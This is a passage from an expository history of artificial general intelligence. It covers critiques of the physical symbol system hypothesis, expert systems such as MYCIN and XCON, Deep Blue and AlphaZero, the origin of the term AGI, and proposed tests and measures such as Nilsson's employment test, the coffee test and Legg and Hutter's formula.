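Other critics argued that the hypothesis was wrong about behaviour, which researchers could hope to test. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus drew their evidence from how people acquire skills. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) describe a chess beginner who follows rules about simple features, such as how many pieces each side has. With practice the player starts to notice things like a weakness on the king's side, and later can tell within seconds whether to attack or defend. An expert simply sees the move. Experts who go back to the rules play as haltingly as they did when learning.

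Common sense may work in the same way. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus discuss attempts to write down what everybody knows about solids and liquids. The rules either took further common sense to apply or became too complicated for a child to know. A child who has spent years splashing water and dropping things may simply have learned what to do in a very large number of cases. Marvin Minsky had hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough, but by 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

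Skilled people would be a counterexample to the claim that symbols are necessary for general intelligence if they used no rules or symbols, but the evidence doesn't quite show that. An expert's brain may use rules that the expert doesn't notice, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus conceded that the opposing account was "not provably mistaken". Newell and Simon had also said that a chess master recognizes tens of thousands of patterns and seldom needs to work things out. The two sides still disagreed about whether the master stores those patterns as symbols. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that matching a new position against stored ones requires a measure of similarity, and nobody could say what that measure was.

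Their case against sufficiency was better. Newell and Simon had wanted to settle the question by experience. By the late 1980s researchers had three decades of it, and had spent much of that time trying and failing to put common sense into rules.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to build robots that stored no description of the world. His paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) describes Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and took empty soda cans from desks. One part of its control system found a can and drove the robot until its arm was in front of the can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert took that one, since it had no plan to revise.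 Brooks explained that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and a robot only has to look.

Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He concluded that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can move and sense. Brooks acknowledged that the same dates also fit another explanation, that progress may have sped up because symbols were such a powerful invention. He answered that robots using symbols performed worse than his own.

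Herbert, the can-collecting robot, was still a narrow system. Brooks complained that AI researchers tried to prove generality by solving obscure puzzles, a disease he called "puzzlitis". He added that nobody would dismiss an elephant's intelligence because it can't play chess. The elephant example is fair, but Newell and Simon's claim was about intelligence of human scope, and Herbert is weak evidence about that. Brooks acknowledged that neither approach was close to general human-level intelligence and that supporters of both were relying on hope.

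In a 2007 defence of Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson granted that Brooks's robots managed without symbols. He suggested claiming only that symbols are necessary for human-level intelligence, which is arguably what Newell and Simon had meant by "general". He also partly conceded the argument from skill, since he expected human-level AI to combine symbolic and non-symbolic processing, especially for perception. If he was right, symbols may be necessary but are not sufficient, and the hypothesis's claim of sufficiency fails unless "symbol" is defined very broadly.

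### How symbols get their meaning

The psychologist Stevan Harnad thought symbolic programs had achieved so little partly because their symbols meant nothing to them. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, he compared such a program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language would go from one meaningless string of characters to another forever.

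Harnad proposed to build meaning up from the senses. A system would first form copies of what its sensors receive, which are enough to tell one horse from another. It would then learn which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. With a stock of these names, it could learn further words from descriptions alone, such as "a foal is a young horse". Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the features, with symbols on top. This is a more careful version of the robot reply, and Searle's answer to that reply would apply here too. But Harnad was also trying to explain what people can do, such as recognizing a horse, and engineers can test whether a machine does that.

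Nilsson thought this objection misread Newell and Simon. They had required symbols to designate things, as "room 12" does when a hotel's computer can use it to lock the room. A dictionary provides no such link. *Symbol Systems* (Anderson and Perlis, 2002) likewise defines a symbol as a pattern that "denotes, designates, or otherwise has meaning". Harnad used a different definition, in which a machine handles tokens purely by their shape and an observer can interpret the whole system as meaning something.

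Nilsson was right about the wording of Newell and Simon's definition, which requires symbols to be connected to the world but includes no account of how to connect them. Harnad had already considered the answer that symbols get their meaning from the right kind of connection to the world, and had replied that making this connection is nearly the whole problem of cognition. It is easy to connect a computer to a door lock, but much harder to get it to apply "horse" correctly to a muddy pony seen from behind.

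### Are neural networks symbol systems?

Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first neural networks in the 1950s, expected intelligent behaviour to be very hard to specify in advance and preferred to build a system that could learn it from examples. Minsky and Papert's proofs of 1969, which helped end most funding for such work, covered only networks with a single layer. In the 1980s researchers returned to networks with several layers. A book on the subject by David Rumelhart and James McClelland sold six thousand copies on its first day, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus.

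Some networks learn a task from examples, with no rules from a programmer. Whether they challenge the claim that symbols are necessary depends on what counts as a symbol. Harnad said that networks are not symbol systems, because the patterns in them don't combine and recombine by rules into larger expressions, as words combine into sentences. A network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships shows why this can be hard to decide. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that some of its units corresponded roughly to features people would use, such as generation or nationality, but most had no meaning anyone could state. Teaching a network one more example could also change what its units responded to.

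Simon took the opposite view. *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) counts as a symbol any pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and use to designate something, even a sensation or a movement. By this standard, even systems designed to act without plans or stored models were "thoroughly symbolic", including ALVINN, a neural network that had learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. Dean Pomerleau, who had developed ALVINN, rejected this description. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) replied that Vera and Simon had "burst the seams" of the physical symbol system hypothesis. They had a point, because if almost every useful signal inside a machine counts as a symbol, it is unsurprising that intelligent machines need symbols.

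A still looser reading counts every one and zero in a computer's memory as a symbol. On this reading, symbols are sufficient for anything that a precisely enough specified process can do, because a digital computer can simulate any such process. Nilsson rejected this defense of the hypothesis because it stretched what Newell and Simon had meant. He also noted that describing a simulated physical process in terms of symbols "can be unmanageably cumbersome".

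Today's language models are neural networks too. If one of them achieved general intelligent action, the consequences for the hypothesis would depend on the reading:

| What counts as a symbol | Is a neural network a symbol system? | What a generally intelligent language model would show |
|---|---|---|
| A token that combines with others by explicit rules and has a systematic meaning (Harnad) | No | Symbols are not necessary, unless training had produced a symbol system inside the network |
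| Any pattern that can designate something (Vera and Simon) | Usually | The hypothesis holds, but hardly anything could have refuted it |
| Any one or zero in a computer's memory | Yes, when it runs on a digital computer | A digital computer can be intelligent |

Harnad's reading is the most useful because it could turn out to be wrong. But a language model is an awkward test of it, because the words it reads and writes are symbols. When it writes out intermediate steps before answering, it creates expressions, keeps them and uses them to decide what to write next, much as Newell and Simon described, although no explicit rules choose the words. When networks could do little more than classify patterns, Touretzky (1987) had already suggested in *Issues in Symbol Processing* that further progress might mean rebuilding the symbolic level out of networks instead of rejecting it. A language model's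 success is therefore good evidence that nobody has to write the rules and facts by hand, but much weaker evidence that intelligence can do without symbols.

Language models are also a problem for the critics. Dreyfus and Dreyfus retold what they called a legend about an army neural network that seemed to recognize tanks hidden among trees but had actually learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. They concluded that a network would have to share people's brain structure and upbringing to generalize as they do. In their earlier article, they had also included human needs, emotions and a vulnerable body among the requirements. Language models have none of these, yet they have learned a good deal of common sense from text. The Dreyfuses were right about the trouble with written rules but seem to have been too pessimistic about networks.

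None of this affects the definition of general intelligent action, which concerns how a system behaves in real situations and doesn't mention symbols. The critics had much the same goal in mind. Brooks called general-purpose, human-level intelligence the "holy grail" of AI, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus faulted neural networks for lacking the common sense to adapt to new contexts. Newell and Simon had compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease. Doctors could recognize a fever long before they knew what caused it, and a tester can likewise see how a machine handles an unfamiliar job without first deciding whether it contains symbols.

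## 1980 to 2017: Systems that did one task well

While philosophers argued over whether a program could understand anything, most people who built AI systems were giving up on general ones. Newell had explained in a 1969 article why special methods were attractive. A method can exploit each fact it assumes about a problem, so one that assumes almost nothing applies to almost every problem but solves most of them slowly. *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* describes Newell's aim as working out how a method's generality, or how wide a range of problems it applies to, relates to its power, or how efficiently it solves them.

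Newell called the general methods "weak" and the special ones "strong", so narrow AI, often called "weak AI", tends to rely on strong methods.

Newell and Simon gave linear programming as an example of a highly structured problem. Suppose a furniture maker has limited wood and labour and wants the most profitable mix of tables and chairs. If every table uses the same materials and earns the same profit, and likewise every chair, a standard procedure can improve a workable plan until no better one exists. The arithmetic may be long, but it includes no wasted steps. If the firm instead wants the shortest route for a van that visits twenty shops, there are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. This problem lacks the structure that the procedure relies on, so a program generally has to search through possible routes.

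Knowledge of a subject can also cut down the search. DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in the mid-1960s, worked out the structure of a chemical compound from the readings of a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. The same atoms can fit together in many ways, and DENDRAL used what chemists know to discard most of these arrangements. Newell, in his *Foreword* (1984) to a book about a later Stanford program, MYCIN, noted that DENDRAL still relied centrally on search and had started as a study of scientific reasoning. He thought MYCIN was the program that showed everyone else what an expert system could be.

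An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge of one subject. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik wrote in *Expert Systems* (1986) that such programs often succeed because of their narrow focus. They suggested asking how well a program does on a specific set of tasks rather than whether it deserves the word "expert".

### MYCIN: good advice that nobody used

MYCIN advised doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory identifies the bacterium, so the program had to decide which of 120 organisms were likely enough to treat, then choose drugs to cover them.

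MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of about 450 if-then rules and 1,000 facts in tables. One rule was that if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the bacteria are *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions. To decide whether *Bacteroides* was present, it looked for rules that ended in *Bacteroides* and tried to establish their conditions from further rules, or by asking the doctor if it had no relevant rules. The doctor could type WHY in reply to a question to see the rule that had prompted it.

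The 0.7 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion and isn't a probability. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). Factors of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82, so the second rule closes 40% of the remaining gap to certainty. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book, concluded that this method was precise enough to pick out a group of likely organisms. Selecting the single best candidate might have needed a more precise one.

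They evaluated the program three times. In the first two studies, specialists who knew they were judging a computer approved about 75% of its advice. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, the team found this discouraging but did not know what score a human expert would get.

The remaining study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each: one from MYCIN, five from Stanford specialists, three from less senior people, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists rated them all without knowing that a program was involved. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for a medical student. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out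 of 80, too little to show that it was better. Although MYCIN's score was lower than before, the result was much stronger because this study compared it with people.

Stanford never tried MYCIN on hospital wards, and the team stopped developing the program's knowledge of infections in 1978. For each consultation, a doctor had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, at a time when few doctors wanted to type anything, and some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building. Hospitals didn't own the expensive kind of machine that could run MYCIN, and MYCIN covered too few diseases to justify buying one. Its builders admitted they had been naive to expect that a program that performed well on an important problem would spread by itself.

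McCarthy (1984) gave another reason for caution in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then, because cholera causes severe diarrhoea that a doctor has to treat directly. MYCIN had no rules for treating the diarrhoea and no way to detect the omission. On another occasion, McCarthy entered that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient, and the program accepted it. MYCIN also had no concept of death, and McCarthy (1986) reported that it returned "unrecognized response" when told that the patient had died.

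McCarthy called such systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend and usually give no warning when a case is outside their competence. He granted that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. That is a reasonable defence of MYCIN as an adviser, but it also means that MYCIN needed a user with common sense. Yu and colleagues' test couldn't have detected the problem, since every case in it was meningitis.

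MYCIN's builders found a more general use for it by removing the medical rules and keeping the part that applied them, which they called EMYCIN. Adding other rules turned EMYCIN into an adviser on lung tests, electronics or tax. But each adviser was as narrow as MYCIN, and EMYCIN suited only diagnosis and similar jobs, where the possible answers can be listed beforehand, and not planning or construction.

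### XCON: a narrow system in a factory

Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, chose from about 400 components for a VAX-11/780, so nearly every machine was different. For each order, somebody had to work out which parts were missing and where some 90 components should go. The company had tried and failed to write a conventional program for this. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott described how he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a program out of rules instead. They called it R1, and it later became better known as XCON.

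XCON worked forwards from a description of the unfinished computer, which it kept in memory. It compared its rules with that description, carried out one that matched, and repeated the process. Under one typical rule, if XCON had chosen to install a module that connects terminals, and a suitable rack had enough free slots, it would then check for panel space. When two rules matched and one was a special case of the other, XCON carried out the special case.

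An order took around 1,000 steps, with an average of three choices at each. A program that explored every combination would have to check 3 to the power 1,000 of them, a number with 478 digits. XCON explored almost none of them because its rules contained enough knowledge to make each choice correctly the first time. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, considered this the main difference between XCON and earlier expert systems. The same rules were useless outside Digital's product range.

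The prototype had 250 rules and took one person about three months to build. McDermott thought it had half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had 750 rules, because special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. In a test on 50 recent orders it made 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details that the human configurers didn't normally work out. Six experts checked the results and recommended putting the program to regular use.

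XCON did worse in the factory than in the test. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly two fifths of those reports came from input errors or misunderstandings, so about 24% of orders involved a fault in the program's rules or parts data. Many people at Digital had expected it to be right at least 90% of the time. McDermott concluded that XCON had been "a very inexperienced configurer", because the 50 test orders were a tiny sample of what customers could ask for.

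Some complaints were unrelated to accuracy. When an order lacked a necessary part, XCON added it, as its builders had intended. But the factory's practice was to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest, so it couldn't use XCON's correct diagrams to assemble the 20% of orders that were incomplete. Programmers had to make XCON produce an additional version without the added parts. They also had to make it account for floor plans, because it had laid out every system as if the customer's room had unlimited length.

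Digital could tolerate these problems because the people who had previously configured the machines checked XCON's diagrams before anyone built from them. It also planned a group of twelve to maintain the program. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and it saved the company an estimated $25 million a year. It needed expensive rewriting to keep working, according to the same page. Digital kept releasing new products, and XCON could not learn about them by itself.

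### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½, got its power mainly from 480 chips designed to generate and evaluate chess positions. With 30 legal moves a turn, there are about 530 quadrillion ways to play the next twelve moves (six for each side). Even at 200 million positions a second, examining them all would take 84 years.

The machine avoided most of that work with alpha-beta pruning, which Newell and Simon dated to about 1958. Suppose the program has found a move that leaves it a pawn ahead, then tries another move and finds that one possible reply would take its queen. It can drop the second move without checking the other 29 replies, because a sensible opponent will choose something at least as damaging. If the program always examined the best moves first, searching twelve moves ahead would require checking only about 1.5 billion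 positions, which would take seven seconds. No program orders moves that well, but Deep Blue typically reached about that depth in the few minutes it had, and went much deeper in lines with checks and captures.

At the end of each line of moves, Deep Blue had to judge a position in which neither side had won yet. It added up the values of some 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file or a poorly protected king. The designers set most of those values by hand, with advice from grandmasters. They also supplied a library of openings and tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces left.

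None of this worked for any other task. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, by If Anyone Builds It, points out that Deep Blue couldn't play even a simpler board game such as checkers. Some of the rules of chess were built into the circuits of its chips, so even a small change, such as letting pawns move backwards, would have meant designing new hardware, while Kasparov could have learned the new rule in a minute.

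### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

This approach worked poorly for Go. A player has around 250 legal moves at a typical turn, and nobody could write down the features of a good position the way Deep Blue's designers had for chess. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, used neural networks to learn them. For its program AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one network on 30 million positions from strong players' games until it could suggest plausible moves, improved it by having it play against itself, and trained another to estimate who was winning. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

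AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, dispensed with the human games. It began with the rules and a network whose weights were random. For any position the network gives each legal move a probability *P* and estimates the result of the game. A search then tries out lines of play, at each point choosing the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average result of the move so far, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is how often it has tried all the moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. With *c* = 1 and *N* = 100, a move with *Q* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.2 that the search has already tried 60 times scores about 0.53. A less successful one with *Q* = 0.4 and *P* = 0.3, tried only nine times, scores 0.7 and gets the next try. If it goes on doing worse, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to the first.

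AlphaZero can learn because its search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. It plays a game against itself using the search. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggested moves are closer to those the search chose, and its estimate of the result is closer to the actual result. The next game starts with a slightly better network, and after millions of games the network is very good.

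After four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a leading conventional program. In a 100-game match, it then won 28 games and drew the other 72. Critics objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a fairer match of 1,000 games, whose results DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. In the first match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. This selective search was much closer to what Newell and Simon had meant by intelligence than Deep Blue's search had been.

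The same method mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, and the chess network had no training in Go. The learning method was therefore more general than any of the systems it produced. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends judging generality by how much something learns instead of how much it knows, and on those grounds calls AlphaGo's algorithms more general than Deep Blue. This is a fair description of the algorithms, but a trained chess network with fixed weights no longer learns, so it is about as narrow as Deep Blue.

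The method also had limits, because it relied on millions of practice games, and a company can't run millions of practice lawsuits. The program could practice this much and always know who had won because all three games have two players, no hidden information, exact rules and an undisputed winner.

Laird and Newell proposed in *A Universal Weak Method* that weak methods might underlie all intelligent systems, with the available knowledge determining how a system searches. AlphaZero combined a general search method with knowledge it had acquired by itself. Newell's trade between generality and power still applied, because AlphaZero's power came from specialising. But it specialised through a training run, whereas MYCIN and XCON had needed years of interviews with experts.

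### Why narrow systems reached customers first

AlphaZero was much better at its task than XCON ever was, but XCON was the one put to practical use. Digital could specify exactly what it wanted from the program, and people could check each result before an error did any damage. Digital could also measure the computing time per order, which rose from about 2.5 minutes at the end of 1979 to about 15 by the following August, after the orders had become more complex and the program had moved to a slower machine. The company wanted less than two minutes, and McDermott expected a faster version to take 1.5. Maintenance was harder to predict, as the rewriting showed.

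MYCIN's task was nearly as well defined, but its errors were harder to measure. A mistake could kill a patient, and if outside specialists reject nearly half of what Stanford's specialists prescribe, a hospital has no agreed standard for judging whether a program is safe.

Banks had an easier problem with cheques. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), Yann LeCun and colleagues described a neural network system that read both printed and handwritten amounts. The bank considered such a machine worth having if it could read half of the cheques with no more than 1% errors and send the rest to human clerks. In a test on business cheques with machine-printed amounts, the system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and passed on the other 17%. It was soon reading millions of cheques a day in the United States. The system had to recognise which cheques it was likely to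 get wrong, but because every input was a cheque, this was far easier than it would be for a medical program that might be given a patient with cholera.

### Many narrow services in place of one general system

Narrow systems might also do general work collectively. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI was developing as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. People already get almost anything they need from an economy of specialists. Drexler expected AI to automate more and more of AI development, so that producing new services would become a service too. The collection, which he called comprehensive AI services, could then take on tasks nobody had planned for, without any single machine that could do everything.

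One objection to Newell and Simon's evidence is that a hundred narrow programs don't add up to a system that can learn the hundred-and-first task. Drexler's scheme answers this because the collection of programs would build a new one for that task. In 1981, McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon was already working on something similar on a small scale. One program would help a salesperson choose the main components, XCON would complete the order, and another program would schedule production and report when the computer could be ready.

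Those programs could work together because they exchanged orders in a fixed format. Longer chains are harder to make reliable. XCON was 98% accurate at its best. If ten services each matched that and their errors were independent, the whole job would come out right about 82% of the time. At 95% each, it would be about 60%. Checks between the steps would help, but XCON's diagrams, which were correct yet unusable, suggest that it isn't always obvious what to check.

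A collection of narrow systems also needs something to assign the work. A hospital could own both MYCIN and an excellent program for treating dehydration, and a patient with cholera would still die if nothing referred the case to the dehydration program. Drexler could count referral as one more service, but that service would have to understand an unfamiliar situation well enough to decide what it required, which is most of what narrow systems lacked. If somebody built such a service, Morris and colleagues would have good reason to call the whole collection an AGI, because they judge a system by what it can do.

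## 1997 to 2019: The name AGI and the first measures of it

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future weapons that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dates the conference to November 1997. Gubrud feared that self-copying factories the size of molecules, combined with advanced AI, would set off an arms race too fast for governments to control. AI mattered to this argument because engineers and soldiers had always slowed such races down by getting tired, making mistakes and sometimes refusing to take part.

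Gubrud defined an AGI as a system that rivals or surpasses the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. It need not be conscious or work like a brain, as long as it can replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Burnell and colleagues quote the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound broader than it was, because Gubrud did not require an AGI to do other things people do, such as comforting a child.

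AI researchers came up with the same phrase independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to build broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled dropping that title as too edgy, since narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he didn't love the phrase but thought it better than the other suggestions. He heard about Gubrud's paper a few years later.

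Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" to mean roughly the same thing as AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided the term partly because Searle had given it a different meaning. They also disliked its opposite, "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built machines as good as Deep Blue.

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) complained that most of the field had abandoned its original goal because the problem had proved so hard, and that people now treated work on it a little like work on perpetual motion. They pointed out that physics rules out perpetual motion machines, but no known science rules out AGI. They also disputed the usual defence of narrow research, that solutions to separate pieces of intelligence would eventually add up to the whole. The best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to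 build it into a complete mind. Deep Blue's chess circuits, for example, would be almost useless to a machine that had to learn a new game from a conversation.

Goertzel and Pennachin described AGI loosely, as AI with some self-understanding and control over itself that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. It must also learn to solve problems that it had no information about when its makers built it. They faulted the General Problem Solver on this point because it learned nothing from the puzzles it solved. They avoided the name "human-level intelligence" because people are so much better at some tasks than at others that it is hard to say what the human level would be for a machine with a very different design. Their definition therefore did not require a machine to match people, unlike Gubrud's and most recent ones.

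None of the projects in the book had come close to AGI, and the serious forecasts its editors had heard ranged from five years to several centuries. With estimates that far apart, researchers needed a way to tell whether they were making progress.

### Getting a job and making coffee

In 2005 Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a program must pass as a person in a typed conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Until AI programs pass, their score is the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably.

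Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the sample of 22 occupations that Nilsson took from an American job listing. The sample includes paralegal, computer programmer, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. At least eight of the 22 are mainly manual, so a program without a body could score at most 14 out of 22, or 64%. These occupations cover a much broader range of work than the cognitive tasks in most recent definitions of AGI.

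Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was too difficult. He answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those jobs. But no single person could do all 22, so a machine that passed would match a whole workforce.

Nilsson's test also doesn't distinguish one general system from many narrow ones, even though he wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs and argued against building a special-purpose system for each. XCON would have earned credit for configuring computers, and a few thousand programs as narrow as XCON could earn a high score without any of them being general. The score therefore measures how much work machines can do, which is useful for studying automation. It measures generality only if one system has to do all the jobs.

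The score is rough even as a measure of automation. It gives geographers the same weight as shop assistants, although far more people work as shop assistants. It also leaves out price, so a machine that washed dishes acceptably for $1,000 an hour would raise the score even though no restaurant would use it.

The coffee test is much less demanding. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, doubted that a robot would ever be able to make coffee in a home it had never entered. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces the remark to a *PC World* interview of July 2007. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) turned it into a test with definite rules.

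The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home. The householder has agreed to the test but has no special knowledge of robots. The robot has to ring or knock, explain why it has come, wait for an invitation and find the kitchen. There it must find the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee the way the householder likes it, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

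Each step requires abilities that researchers usually study separately. The robot needs vision to find its way around, language to ask about milk, and enough understanding of gestures to follow a finger pointing at a cupboard. It also has to pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup. Adams and colleagues thought that combining these abilities would be the real advance, because "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them". If the filters have run out, for example, the robot has to discover that itself. This is close to what Newell and Simon meant by a real situation.

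Adams and colleagues estimated that a ten-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice in different kitchens. They also argued that cheating would be very hard, because a programmer could store the instructions for every coffee maker on the market but not every sequence of movements for every kitchen. They thought the only economical approach would be to build a robot that could learn, and that such a robot could then learn similar chores.

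That last step is doubtful, because a company with enough money could record coffee-making in a million kitchens and train a robot that did nothing else. Passing would be impressive and useful, but it would not show that the robot could learn a different task, such as changing a bed.

Goertzel proposed a test of intermediate difficulty, in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes as other students do and earns a degree. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), there is still no generally accepted test for AGI.

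### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a mathematical measure that involves no comparison with people. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then made "wide range" as wide as possible. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

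- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything it has seen so far.
- μ is an environment. It responds to each action with something for the agent to observe and a reward, which may be zero. In a chess environment the actions are moves, and the reward comes from winning.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it.
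- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one of 10 bits.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could produce.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many such environments, so the sum could be infinite if they all counted equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following the old principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust.

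Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, one of two buttons always pays a reward. In the second, the paying button alternates. The third is chess. One agent is a chess program that presses buttons at random, and the other learns quickly but has only just started playing chess. (The complexities are invented, and the real figure for chess would be far higher.)

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
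|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The paying button alternates | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 5 | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The chess program scores 0.5/4 + 0.5/8 + 1/32, or about 0.22. The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.33. An unweighted average would put the chess program ahead by 0.67 to 0.60. The weights reverse the order because they favor an agent that can pick up simple patterns wherever they occur.

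The weights also make the measure a poor guide to usefulness. A program that simulated anything like an accounts department would be very long, so that environment has almost no weight. With any ordinary choice of programming language, an agent would raise its score more by mastering a trivial button game than by mastering every human occupation.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, mainly because nobody can calculate K. To prove that a program is the shortest that produces an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether a program will eventually finish. A tester who finds a shorter program can lower the estimate of K, but in general can't know whether an even shorter one exists. Adding up the rewards is similarly difficult, because an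 agent that has earned nothing after a million steps may still earn something later.

K also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and the chess program might score higher than the learner. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore avoids a human standard only by depending on the choice of language.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object that strong performance across all computable environments is impossible with finite resources. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem is a weak objection here because it assumes that all problems count equally, while Legg and Hutter's formula gives them different weights. The formula is also a scale, which can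 rank real systems even if none gets near the top. A stronger objection is that nobody can use the formula as a test. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that they would first have to solve various practical problems.

### The cost of thinking

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that would get the highest possible score. Goertzel and Pennachin explain that it may need infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor. A second version, AIXItl, in essence tries every program up to a fixed length and running time and uses the best one. The number of possible programs 1,000 bits long, about the space taken up by 125 typed characters, has 302 digits.

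Goertzel and Pennachin concluded from this work that if intelligence means maximising some function of a system's behaviour, creating AGI is basically a problem of saving time and memory. On Newell and Simon's view, nearly all the work would remain, because a machine that could examine every possibility would hardly need intelligence.

Pei Wang, who contributed a chapter to the book, built this view into his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. In his account, an intelligent system has limited memory and computing power, faces tasks that can arrive at any time with deadlines, and has to guess when it can't be certain. By this standard, AIXI isn't intelligent at all. Goertzel and Pennachin found this odd, because AIXI could solve any problem at least as well as any real machine.

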